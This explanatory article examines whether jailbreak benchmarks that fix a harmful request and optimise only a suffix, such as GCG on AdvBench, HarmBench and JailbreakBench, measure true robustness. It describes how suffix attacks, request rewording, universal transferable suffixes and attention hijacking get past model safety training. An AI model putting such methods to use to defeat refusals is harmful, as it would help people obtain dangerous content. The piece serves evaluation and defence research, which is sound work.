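# Do jailbreak benchmarks that fix the harmful request and optimise only a prefix or suffix measure real robustness?

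## How a jailbreak benchmark produces a robustness score

A jailbreak benchmark is a standard test of how reliably a chat model refuses harmful requests when someone tries to get round the refusal. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign a probability to every token that could come next. They write by repeatedly picking a next token and adding it to the text. They learn from enormous amounts of internet text, including plenty of material that their developers would not want them to repeat. Developers therefore add safety training, which teaches the model to recognise and refuse requests for such things as malware or weapons. A jailbreak is a message that obtains the harmful answer despite this training.

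A jailbreak benchmark usually produces a single percentage, the share of harmful requests for which the jailbreak worked, and readers tend to take a low percentage as a sign that the model is robust. How well the percentage measures robustness depends on what the simulated attacker could type. In many tests, the wording of the harmful request is fixed, and an algorithm searches only for a short string to put before or after it. A real attacker can also reword the request.

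### Requests, attack, judge, success rate

This example uses a harmless request in place of a real benchmark entry. Suppose an office has trained its chatbot never to help anyone open the biscuit tin, and wants to know whether the training holds. Its benchmark contains the request "Explain how to open the biscuit tin without the key." The goal behind the request is to learn how to open the tin without the key, and many other sentences would ask for that equally well.

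An attack turns each request into a prompt, the whole message the user sends. The chat software then wraps that message in a template that marks who is speaking and often includes standing instructions from the operator. The attacker normally controls only the message. A judge decides whether the model's answer counts as harmful, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests that lead to an answer judged harmful.

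Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write the rate for a single entry y in the list as

ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) · Σ c(f_T(x_i), y)

where the attack g has produced N prompts x_1 … x_N, f_T(x_i) is the answer of model f to the i-th prompt, cut off after T tokens, and the judge c returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The headline figure averages this over the list. T looks like a technicality, but when Mazeika and colleagues varied it they found that it could change the ASR by up to 30% under the judges then in use, and that earlier papers had not agreed on a value. They fixed it at 512.

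The crudest judges look for stock refusal phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) lists 29 strings, including "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and counts any answer that contains none of them as a successful attack. HarmBench uses a language model fine-tuned to judge answers. It counts a clear attempt at the harmful task as a success even if the attempt is faulty, such as malware that would not run, so that a model doesn't score as more robust because it is incompetent. Other benchmarks give a general-purpose model written instructions for judging. Each kind of judge makes different mistakes.

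### Three lists of requests

AdvBench is the oldest of three lists that recur throughout this literature. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with 500 harmful strings, which the model should never output, and 500 "harmful behaviours", which are requests phrased as instructions. Later papers report 520 behaviours. Many of them ask for the same thing in different words, and when Mazeika and colleagues merged these, 58 remained. Researchers often use a smaller selection for this reason.

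HarmBench has 510 behaviours, of which 400 are text only and 110 come with an image. The text behaviours comprise 200 standard requests like those in AdvBench, 100 requests for copyrighted material, and 100 contextual requests that refer to a supplied passage. HarmBench includes the contextual requests because many of the standard ones can be answered with a search engine. One member of the team spent ten minutes on each of 20 sampled entries and found answers online for 50% of those from AdvBench and none of the contextual ones from HarmBench. The benchmark uses 100 behaviours for development and 410 for testing.

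*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is a smaller benchmark of 100 harmful behaviours, 55% of them new and the rest from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition. It pairs each one with a harmless behaviour on the same topic, to catch models that score well by refusing everything. Each row of the dataset has a "goal" field, which holds the wording of the request, and a "target" field, which holds the opening of a compliant answer. The target is included because the best-known attack uses it.

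### The fixed-request attack

That attack is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published together with AdvBench. It leaves the request as it stands and adds a string after it:

prompt = request + suffix

A prefix is a string added before the request, a suffix is one added after it, and "affix" covers both. A fixed-request attack keeps the request constant and varies only an optimised affix.

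To improve a suffix step by step, an algorithm needs a number that moves a little when the suffix gets a little better. A judge's yes or no is no use for that, since, as Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, point out, it cannot put two neighbouring candidates in order. GCG uses a substitute. It takes the opening words of a compliant answer, the target prefix, and measures how probable the model finds them. For the office chatbot the target prefix would be "Sure, here is how to open the biscuit tin without the key". With t_1 … t_H as its tokens, the quantity to minimise is

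L(suffix) = −log p(t_1 … t_H | request + suffix) = −Σ log p(t_i | request + suffix, t_1 … t_(i−1))

The probability of the whole phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. If the model gives the phrase a probability of one in a thousand, the loss is about 6.9. The loss falls to about 0.7 at one in two and to zero at certainty.

Zou and colleagues give two reasons for optimising the suffix to produce the opening words of an answer rather than the whole harmful answer. A complete answer would be only one of many acceptable ones, and perhaps not one the model is likely to write. It would also tie the suffix to a single request. They found that a model that begins by agreeing usually continues to do so. They also considered targeting only the first word, but a suffix that told the model to ignore the question and tell a joke would make "Sure" very likely without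 producing anything harmful. The target prefix therefore repeats the request. It is still only a proxy for a harmful answer. Rando and Vaiter (2026) note in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* that a model can produce the target prefix exactly and then refuse in the next sentence, and that the judge has to catch such cases.

Searching for the suffix is awkward because tokens are discrete, so the search can't change a token slightly the way it could make a pixel slightly darker. GCG starts from a suffix of 20 filler tokens. For every position, it uses the gradient of the loss (how steeply the loss rises or falls as the input changes) to estimate which replacement tokens would lower the loss. These estimates are rough, so GCG uses them only to make a shortlist. It then picks hundreds of single-token swaps at random from the shortlist, runs the model on each, and keeps the swap with the lowest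 actual loss. It repeats these steps with the new suffix. The original experiments used 500 steps with 512 swaps each, for a total of 256,000 runs of the model.

That last number is the attack's budget, its limit for each request, and budgets vary widely. In attacks on the open model Vicuna, Chao and colleagues record 256,000 queries per request for GCG and an average of 34 for PAIR, which uses a second language model to write the prompts. GCG also needs the model's weights to compute gradients. To attack a closed model, evaluators optimise the suffix on an open model and then reuse it on the closed one. This works some of the time because certain suffixes succeed with many requests and on several models.

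The suffixes that come out look like a keyboard accident: fragments of words, brackets, bits of code. Researchers measure this kind of strangeness with perplexity, which applies the same negative log-probability to the prompt instead of the answer, and averages it:

perplexity(x_1 … x_n) = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(x_i | x_1 … x_(i−1)))

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Ordinary prose has a lower perplexity than nonsense. GCG's objective does not reward readable text, so some defences block any message whose perplexity is above a threshold.

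Published success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat differ widely, even when each study optimises a separate suffix for every request. Zou and colleagues report 56% on 100 AdvBench behaviours, Mazeika and colleagues report 34.5% on the 200 standard behaviours of HarmBench, and Chao and colleagues report 3% on the 100 behaviours of JailbreakBench. Chao and colleagues attribute their low figures mainly to harder requests and a more conservative judge. They also let the model write only 150 tokens, whereas HarmBench allows 512. Anyone who quotes one of these rates as the model's susceptibility to GCG should also name the request list and the judge that produced it.

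### Suffix papers in 2026

GCG is three years old, and its set-up is still in use. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) describes suffix attacks as a standard tool for automated red-teaming, which means using software to find a model's failures. Rando and Vaiter (May 2026) write that jailbreak attacks generally fix the instruction and optimise a small component around it.

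Several 2026 papers keep the harmful request fixed and optimise only a suffix, either as their main attack or as a baseline. *TAO-Attack* (2026) optimises a 20-token suffix on a selection from AdvBench and reports attack success rate (ASR) as its main result. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) restates the GCG loss and aims to find a more effective suffix with less computation. *CRaFT* (2026), which studies refusal features inside the model, uses GCG as a baseline, run from the HarmBench code with its default settings. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) optimises one 20-token suffix on 20 HarmBench behaviours and tests it on the 200 standard ones. Its method runs several short searches and continues the most promising, which raises GCG's ASR on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 43.7% to 78.7%. The requests stay the same, so the whole gain of 35 percentage points comes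 from a better search through the same set of suffixes. Llama-2-7B-Chat dates from 2023, and models of that age are common in this line of work.

*Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter version, in which the attacker is given "a fixed harmful user prompt" and adds nothing to it. The attacker instead alters the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model, and keeps the changes so small that the visible text stays identical. Only someone who runs the model on their own machine could do this.

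### What each kind of attack may change

Affix search is one of several families of jailbreak attack. An attack's admissible set is the set of all prompts it may use, and the biscuit-tin request shows how much these sets differ between attacks.

| Family | What may change | The prompt, in outline |
|---|---|---|
| Affix search | Only the added string | Explain how to open the biscuit tin without the key. [20 optimised tokens] |
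| Template | The text around the request | [A story or role that sets the scene] Explain how to open the biscuit tin without the key. |
| Rewriting by another model | Everything, provided the goal survives | I look after the office kitchen and the tin has jammed. What are my options? |
| Random character changes | Spelling and capitals | ExPlain hwo to oepn the biscuit tin wihtout the key. |

Of the 16 text attacks that Mazeika and colleagues compared, seven optimise a suffix: three variants of GCG and four older methods. The template family includes jailbreaks that people had posted online, and the evaluator pastes each request into them unchanged. The rewriting family includes PAIR and its tree-based variant TAP, in which an attacking model proposes a prompt, receives the target's response and tries again. These are free-prompt attacks because they can choose the whole message. The attack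 in the last row requires only many attempts. One of the defences in JailbreakBench uses the same operation, making ten copies of an incoming prompt and randomly changing 10% of the characters in each.

Some attacks combine families. Chao and colleagues tested one that uses both a carefully hand-made template and a random search. It succeeded on 90% of their requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 3% for GCG. Optimisation-based attacks often keep the request fixed, but some change it. Wu and colleagues sort jailbreaks into handcrafted, model-generated and optimisation-based ones, and place their own method in the last group. Their method rewords the request by replacing words with synonyms, deleting some, inserting others and swapping neighbours, under a rule that protects the keywords. They then score it on AdvBench and HarmBench, as others do.

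### Where the restriction sits

HarmBench and JailbreakBench fix the list of harmful requests, but an attack can turn each request into any prompt. In a table comparing HarmBench's kind of testing with older work on small perturbations, Mazeika and colleagues describe the newer kind as "All possible inputs allowed". They did not include several phrasings of the same behaviour in the list because they regard rephrasing as a possible part of an attack. JailbreakBench defines the attacker's task as finding any sequence of tokens, of any length, that leads to an answer the judge classifies as fulfilling the goal. It does not allow the attacker to edit the system prompt or write the first words of the model's answer.

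The restriction to an affix therefore comes from the attack and carries over to the score. In HarmBench, for example, Mazeika and colleagues trained a model called R2D2 to withstand GCG by generating GCG suffixes against it throughout training. On the full text list, GCG then reached an ASR of 5.5%, while PAIR reached 48.0% and TAP 60.8% with the same model, requests and judge. The bare requests succeeded 14.2% of the time, so adding an optimised suffix made them less likely to succeed.

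R2D2 is an extreme example because it was trained against the same attack it then resisted. Attacks with more freedom also do not always score higher. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG reached 32.5% and the two rewriting attacks only 9.3% each. An attack's score also depends on how well it searches, and HarmBench concedes that it may have weakened some attacks by replacing the closed models they relied on with a weaker open one to save money. Still, R2D2 looks far more robust than Llama-2-7B-Chat if only the GCG results are considered, but less robust if only the TAP results are.

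## Stating what the score is meant to estimate

To say whether R2D2 or Llama-2-7B-Chat is more robust, an evaluator needs a definition of robustness that does not depend on how well a particular attack searches.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR like a clinical trial result, as an estimate of something beyond the trial. If 65% of patients survive three years on a new treatment and 40% on the old one, that is a reason to prefer the new one. If the 65% is actually a two-year rate, the comparison is invalid, however many patients took part. They say that what an ASR estimates depends on what counts as success, which goals attackers might have, and the conditions attackers work under, such as their resources and information. The admissible set is one of those conditions.

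### Robustness over an admissible set

Suppose an attacker has a list of goals and may use any prompt in the admissible set S. A prompt succeeds if the model responds with the harmful information or act that the goal is after. Robustness and vulnerability over S are then

R(S) = share of goals for which no prompt in S succeeds

V(S) = 1 − R(S)

If S contains at least one prompt that makes the office chatbot explain how to open the biscuit tin, that goal counts towards V(S), even if nobody finds the prompt.

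Now give the attacker a larger set S′, which contains everything in S and more. Prompts that worked before still work, so every vulnerable goal stays vulnerable, and others may join them:

if S ⊆ S′, then R(S′) ≤ R(S)

Prompts that consist of a request plus an affix are a small part of what a user could type. Giving the attacker more freedom can lower a model's true robustness or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. A model's robustness to affixes is therefore an upper limit on its robustness to all prompts.

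An attack can try only some of the prompts in S. Each success proves that a goal is vulnerable, but a failure doesn't rule out that another prompt in S would succeed. The measured ASR is therefore a lower bound on V(S). *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) interprets attacks on image classifiers the same way, treating the result as an upper bound on robustness. It also shows that random testing can establish little. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker who searches deliberately may find one much sooner.

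The lower bound depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge counts 30 successes in 100 goals but ten of those answers are harmless, the attack has proved only 20 goals vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that evaluators want to measure success by the real criteria, and that the judge is often a highly imperfect proxy for them.

Success can also depend on chance, because chat software often picks tokens partly at random. A prompt that works 1% of the time will usually fail on a single try, but it has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries. The evaluator has to decide how many tries to allow and whether one success is enough, and this choice changes what the ASR estimates.

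### Restriction error and search error

A fixed-request test can understate vulnerability for two reasons. Prompts outside the admissible set may succeed, and the test never tries them. This is the restriction error. Prompts inside the set may also succeed without the search finding them, which is the search error. If S is the set of prompts made of the request plus an affix, and U is the set of all prompts a user could send, then

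V(U) − ASR = [V(U) − V(S)] + [V(S) − ASR]

The first bracket is the restriction error and the second is the search error. Here is an invented example with 100 goals:

| Admissible set | Goals with a working prompt | Goals for which the search found one | Search error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request plus affix | 40 | 30 | 10 points |
| Any prompt | 70 | 25 | 45 points |

The affix test reports an ASR of 30%, although 70 goals are vulnerable. Of the missing 40 points, 30 are restriction error and 10 are search error. The free-prompt test has no restriction error but reports a lower ASR because its search misses more. A better search would raise the ASR in both tests, but the affix test could not exceed 40% however much computation it used.

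In practice the evaluator never sees the middle column, but comparing two measured results can still reveal a search error. A rewriting attack can send any message, including the ones GCG found, yet in the HarmBench results for Llama-2-7B-Chat both rewriting attacks scored 23 points below GCG's 32.5%. If the judge was right, each fell at least 23 points short of V(U). The R2D2 figures suggest a similar error, since an attacker free to omit the GCG suffix would have done better by doing so.

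Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this kind of result a hardness inversion, meaning that the model appears more robust to an attacker who has strictly more power. They read it as a sign that the evaluation is incomplete, since the stronger attacker could always copy the weaker one. Carlini and colleagues and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) both recommend running several attacks and scoring each item by whichever attack did best on it. In the invented example, if both attacks succeeded on the same ten goals, together they would find 45 vulnerable goals, which is closer to the true 70 than either attack came alone.

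A larger set is harder to search because the same number of evaluations covers less of it. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens (32,000²⁰) and about 10⁴⁵⁰ sequences of 100 tokens (32,000¹⁰⁰). GCG runs the model 256,000 times, which covers roughly one suffix in 10⁸⁵. Rando and Vaiter searched for whole prompts of 100 tokens with no request in them and allowed 100,000 evaluations per target, which covers about one sequence in 10⁴⁴⁵. They found this harder than searching for a suffix.

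The difficulty of a search depends on how common the working prompts are and how well the search can tell when it is getting closer, as well as on the number of possible sequences. The 10⁴⁵⁰ sequences include many ordinary English messages, and a person who rewords a request writes one of these at the first attempt. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; a different Rando) describes automated optimisation over text as extremely inefficient and close to random search, and notes that the best attacks often come from human experts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that building a robust defence "often appears deceptively easy" if evaluators use only static attacks or small computing budgets. A low ASR from a free-prompt attack may mean only that the attack searched badly.

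An evaluator can also define S by something other than a fixed request. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) computes perplexity from a simple model of short word sequences and excludes prompts above a threshold. With the same amount of computation, attacks adapted to this limit had a lower ASR than their unrestricted versions on all the safety-trained models tested. The adapted GCG still did better than attacks designed to produce fluent text.

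### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers had the same argument about image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" to a picture. In the usual test, the evaluator supplies a picture and the attacker may change each pixel only slightly, for example by up to 8/255 of its range. The evaluator then counts how many pictures the classifier mislabels after such changes. The limit keeps the correct label the same. Without it, the attacker could replace the cat with a dog, and "dog" would be the right answer.

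Gilmer and colleagues looked for real attackers who would be limited to changes nobody could notice, and found no compelling example. Yet they counted well over fifty recent papers that allowed only small changes, many of which gave security as their motivation. These papers commonly described a stop sign altered so subtly that only a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a vandal could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. Spammers also have no original picture to stay close to, and can make any image that gets their advertisement past the filter.

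Gilmer and colleagues recall an older distinction between a spammer who must get one particular message through and a spammer who will accept any message that does. This is close to the difference between a request and a goal. A fixed-request attack resembles the first spammer, while someone who wants the biscuit tin open and doesn't care how the question is worded is closer to the second.

Gilmer and colleagues also measured how much a narrow test could overstate robustness. The best defence for a standard set of handwritten digits had survived many attacks that changed no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They removed that limit but altered only the background, so that a person could still read the digit. The defence was 0% robust to these changes. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also worked well, with a median of six queries and no access to the model's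 internals. The defence was robust, but only to the kind of changes allowed in the original test.

Carlini and colleagues think more highly of the small-change test, although Ian Goodfellow is an author of both papers. They agree that it is highly limited and doesn't match real threats well, but its advantage is that claims about it are precise enough for other people to check and disprove. In line with the inequality for R(S), they hold that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker too, but that passing doesn't show a model will withstand one.

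They also advise anyone who attacks a defence to stay within the limits its designers stated, and anyone who claims general robustness to test more widely. By this standard, "GCG with a 20-token suffix succeeded on 3% of these requests" is a sound result, but the claim "This model is robust to jailbreaks" needs evidence from other admissible sets.

Rando and colleagues point out that the comparison fails in one respect. Whether "cat" is a wrong answer depends on the picture, so it makes sense to allow only small changes to the picture. But a harmful answer is harmful whatever prompt produced it, so the task doesn't limit how far a prompt may stray from the original request. They do see a need to exclude some trivial prompts, such as asking a model to repeat harmful text the user has just pasted in. This reveals no new weakness, because the attacker already had the text.

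### Why the set cannot be unlimited

A theorem in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) suggests that many models would have no robustness to measure if an evaluator instead allowed every prompt of any length.

They give every sentence a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good), and write the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture of two parts:

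P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before anyone has typed anything. Safety training can make α tiny. A prompt s changes the weights, and by Bayes' rule the odds of the ill-behaved component become

[α / (1 − α)] · [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

Text that is much more likely under P₋ than under P₊ therefore pushes the model towards P₋. An attacker has to find enough such text to overcome P₋'s small starting weight.

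The theorem has three assumptions:

- α is greater than zero.
- P₋ stays ill-behaved after every prompt, with an expected score no higher than some negative number γ.
- The two components stay distinguishable. On text drawn from P₋, the average of log(P₋/P₊) for the next sentence stays above some β > 0, however long the text already is.

Under these assumptions, for any ε > 0 there is a prompt after which the model's expected score is below γ + ε. A prompt of the following length, in sentences, is enough:

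(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Suppose the ill-behaved component of the office chatbot has a weight α of one in a billion, with β = 5 and ε = 0.1. With natural logarithms, the formula gives (20.7 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5, or about five sentences. Each sentence multiplies the component's odds by roughly 150, so four bring it close to even odds. If further safety training made α a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only about 1.4 more sentences. If the model instead wrote 100 answers and kept the best-behaved one, the attacker would need less than one more.

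Wolf and colleagues summarise their result as applying to any behaviour that the model shows with non-zero probability, but the formal assumptions are stronger. A chatbot might have a one-in-a-million chance of revealing a secret in each reply, whatever the user types. No prompt can raise that chance, because the model has no component that a prompt could make dominant. Yet a user who asked a million times would have about a 63% chance of getting the secret. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) makes the corresponding distinction between a meaning that a model can reach with some probability and one that a user can make it reach almost surely. To rule out the first kind of failure, the evaluator has to limit the number of attempts as well as the prompts.

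Any model can be written as a mixture on paper, but the evidence that a real model has a component that stays bad and stays distinguishable is indirect. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract the components of Llama 2 13B chat, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used it in place of P₋. For the trait "agreeableness", they estimated β at about 20. Text sampled from the badly behaved copy turned the original chat model towards bad behaviour after about three sentences, close to the length their fitted curve predicted. Placing a protective instruction first delayed this by about one sentence. These results support the mechanism for one family of models and for traits such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration. They are weaker evidence about requests for detailed instructions, where a model may have had far more safety training.

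The theorem also guarantees less than a jailbreak. It guarantees a bad next sentence, but the model could still refuse in the one after, just as it could refuse after producing a target prefix. It covers only the model, not any separate filter that might block the message first. The prompt can be any sufficiently long text, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a 20-token suffix exists for a given request.

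Other work supports the same conclusion without relying on this mixture. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) tested how far a short added string can control the next token after a passage of Wikipedia text. Over 97% of the time, adding at most ten tokens could make the model output the correct next token. Adding four or fewer could make some of the least likely tokens the most likely. A single token is much easier to force than a harmful answer, but the result shows that a low starting probability is poor protection. *Mission Impossible* (2024) proves a different theorem, that for an attacker of limited strength a jailbreak exists with high probability unless the model's distribution is concentrated in an extremely safe region. That condition is also hard to check for a real model.

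If these results hold even roughly, R(U) will be near zero for most chat models once attackers have unlimited prompts and attempts, so it can't rank those models. Carlini and colleagues deal with the same problem in image classification. An attack with no limit on its changes should succeed 100% of the time, and a lower rate means something is wrong with the attack. They therefore recommend reporting how large a change was needed instead of the success rate.

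Text has no agreed measure of distance, but an evaluator can measure the effort an attack takes in queries, computation, prompt length or working hours. If S(k) is the set of prompts that an attacker could find and send with effort of at most k, then R(S(k)) can only stay level or fall as k rises. Two models may both reach zero, but at very different values of k.

Keeping the request fixed is a different kind of limit, because it excludes prompts that take an attacker almost no effort to write. A person can reword a request in a few seconds, while finding a GCG suffix takes hundreds of thousands of model runs. Real attackers have no reason to keep the request fixed, so this restriction must be justified by what it does for the measurement.

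## Reasons to keep the harmful request fixed

The simplest argument for fixing the request is that it keeps the user's intent clear. If a prompt contains the sentence "Explain how to open the biscuit tin without the key", a chatbot that explains has failed to refuse. If an attack rewords this as "I look after the office kitchen and the tin has jammed", the user could be a thief or the person who looks after the kitchen, so answering may be reasonable. Mazeika and colleagues call a request "dual-intent" if people might make it for good or bad reasons, such as a request for encryption code, which is as useful for security software as for ransomware. They found such requests throughout earlier benchmarks, and went through their own HarmBench list several times to remove or alter them. An attack that can reword the request may bring the ambiguity back.

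Attackers have good reason to make their requests ambiguous, so a test made up of explicit requests covers only attackers who state their aims openly. A suffix can also make the request harder for the model to parse than for a human reader. When Zou and colleagues joined three suffixes together, GPT-4 more often failed to parse the message and replied with a request for clarification.

Fixing the request also makes attacks easier to compare. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier work, with so little overlap that nobody could rank the attacks. If every attack is tested on the same 100 requests, none can score higher because its requests were easier. But this only requires a fixed list of goals, which HarmBench and JailbreakBench also use to test attacks that rewrite the request.

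The judge also needs a fixed statement of the behaviour to decide whether an attack succeeded. Under HarmBench's rules, an answer doesn't count if it is vague, very short, or harmful but does something other than the stated behaviour. That statement can stay fixed while the prompt takes any form, as in the task that Chao and colleagues set attackers. But fixing the request too guarantees that the prompt asked for the stated behaviour, whereas a rewritten request may have drifted towards something milder.

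The search is also easier with a fixed request. The request already specifies the topic, so the suffix only has to prevent a refusal. Even then, Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes to produce one GCG prompt for a model the size of Llama-2-7B. This is a good reason for designers of search algorithms to work on suffixes, but it doesn't justify leaving out rewording. One member of Zou's team spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request on which their attack had failed against GPT-3.5, changing only the readable part of the prompt. Nearly all of them then worked, often after a change as small as asking for a tutorial instead of instructions. This was an informal exercise with one person and one model, but fixed-request tests exclude even this brief rewording.

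Another reason to keep the request fixed is that a real user knows the question but not the answer, whereas an attack that steers the model towards a complete answer needs that answer in advance. Zou and colleagues tested something close to this with AdvBench's harmful strings, using texts the attacker already had. The optimised tokens made up the whole message and had to make the model output one exact string, which they did for 88% of the strings on Vicuna-7B and 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. An attack that adds a suffix to a request needs only the question, because the target opening of the response just repeats it. This is a sound reason to exclude attacks that require the answer, but not to exclude rewording the request, since anyone who knows the question can rephrase it.

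### Suffixes that work on many requests

A stronger argument for fixing the request is that suffixes can be reusable. Someone with suitable hardware could spend hours finding a suffix and then post it online, where people with no technical skill could paste it after any request. The person searching can't know what those people will ask, so the suffix has to work without changes to the request. Zou and colleagues give this as their reason for not changing the request.

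"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" optimised a suffix on 25 requests together, adding each new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. On 100 requests not used in the search, the suffix succeeded for 98% with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. The paper also tested suffixes from open models on the closed models of 2023, with up to four suffixes for each of 388 requests. At least one worked for 86.6% of the requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2.

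Newer closed models seem to resist reused suffixes better. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports a test of GCG suffixes, optimised on the small open model Qwen3-4B, against seven other models. The attack success rate was below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but above 20% on much larger Qwen models. The test used prompt injections, in which the attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads, so these figures are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. They suggest that the threat from a posted suffix depends heavily on whether the target is related to the model the suffix was optimised on.

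### Crossing 1,200 suffixes with 741 requests

Because the suffix and the request are separate pieces of text, an experimenter can combine any suffix with any request. Ben-Tov and colleagues did this with Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google. They ran GCG 300 times, each time on a single AdvBench request, and collected 1,200 suffixes by keeping some of the intermediate ones as well as the final ones. They then added each suffix to each of 741 requests, 520 from AdvBench and 221 from the harder StrongREJECT, to produce 889,200 prompts.

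They graded each answer from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT's own judge and counted 0.65 or more as a success. The universality score of a suffix s is its success rate over all the requests:

U(s) = (1/741) · Σ c(q, s)

where c(q, s) is 1 if the suffix succeeds with request q and 0 otherwise. If the results form a grid with a row for each suffix and a column for each request, U(s) is the average of a row. The average of a column shows how easily a request gives way to suffixes. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) examines both questions, with 10,000 suffixes for each model.

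Although the search had used only one request, most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%. In a separate experiment, suffixes optimised on a single request had an average universality of 11.2% on Gemma2-2B, 35.1% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and only 2.1% on Llama-3.1-8B.

Ben-Tov and colleagues explain the variation through attention, the part of a language model that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The last tokens before the answer belong to the chat template and mark the start of the model's turn. When they blocked attention from the suffix to these template tokens, nearly all successful jailbreaks failed, while blocking the suffix's other connections only occasionally made them fail. They also paired 300 failed prompts with successful ones that made the same request. Copying the attention output at the template tokens from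 the successful prompt into the failed one made most of the failed jailbreaks work.

They then measured how much of the attention output at the last template token came from the suffix. If a is the whole output, a list of numbers, and a_suffix is the part contributed by the suffix, the dominance score is

D(suffix) = ⟨a_suffix, a⟩ / ‖a‖²

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which measures how far two lists point in the same direction. The scores of all the tokens add up to 1, so a score of 0.9 means the suffix supplied nine tenths of the output. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as the other kinds of suffix compared, including a handwritten one that orders the model to agree. In some layers (the model's successive stages of processing), the harmful request contributed almost nothing. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking. It weakens the argument from clear intent,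 because the request remains in the prompt but has little influence where the model begins its answer.

Suffixes that hijacked more strongly also tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between hijacking strength and universality was 0.55 in the layer where the link was strongest (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). The reported 95% interval of 0.47 to 0.62 may be too narrow, because the suffixes came from only 300 searches and some were earlier versions of others. A correlation of this size leaves much of the variation unexplained.

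Two interventions suggest that hijacking helps cause universality. When the researchers rewarded hijacking during the search, average universality rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma2-2B and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. When they weakened the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's message to the template, the ASR on a selected set of GCG prompts fell from 60% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model, while scores on ordinary tasks fell by at most about two percentage points.

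*AnchorRep* (2026) suggests that how well a suffix is optimised also affects whether it generalises. In a test of 15 suffixes, those that GCG had optimised less successfully worked better on other requests, and suffixes with a loss of at least 1.5 succeeded 71.3% of the time. The proposed explanation is that a long search overfits the suffix to the exact wording of one request. Fifteen suffixes are too few to establish this, but Zou and colleagues saw a similar pattern between models, with success on closed models rising and then falling as their search went on.

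These findings apply only to suffixes. A rewritten request has to be rewritten again for each new goal, so it has no universality score. The hijacking explanation covers text placed directly before the template tokens. Even there, the handwritten suffixes in the comparison hijacked much less than GCG's. A model could therefore resist hijacking and still answer a reworded request. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested their defence only on GCG prompts and left other kinds of attack to future work.

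### Does a suffix depend on its original request?

If a suffix worked only with the request used to find it, every new request would need its own search. *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) tested this by using 1,686 suffixes from a collection released by Ben-Tov and colleagues to train a small network to produce new suffixes of the same kind. The network doesn't take a request as input, so it can't adapt a suffix to one.

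The researchers generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 AdvBench requests that had not been used to find the original suffixes. They counted a request as a success if at least one of its suffixes worked. None of the suffixes used for training came from the target models.

| Target model | Released | Requests with at least one success in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2022–23 | 99% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 2023 | 96% |
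| Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B | 2023 | 100% each |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 45% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2024 | 100% |
| Mistral-Small-24B and Olmo-3.1-32B | 2025 | 100% each |

Most of these models are at least two years old, and the two from 2025 are open models much weaker than the best of their time. The results show that recent safety training doesn't by itself stop such suffixes, but they provide little evidence about the leading closed models of 2026.

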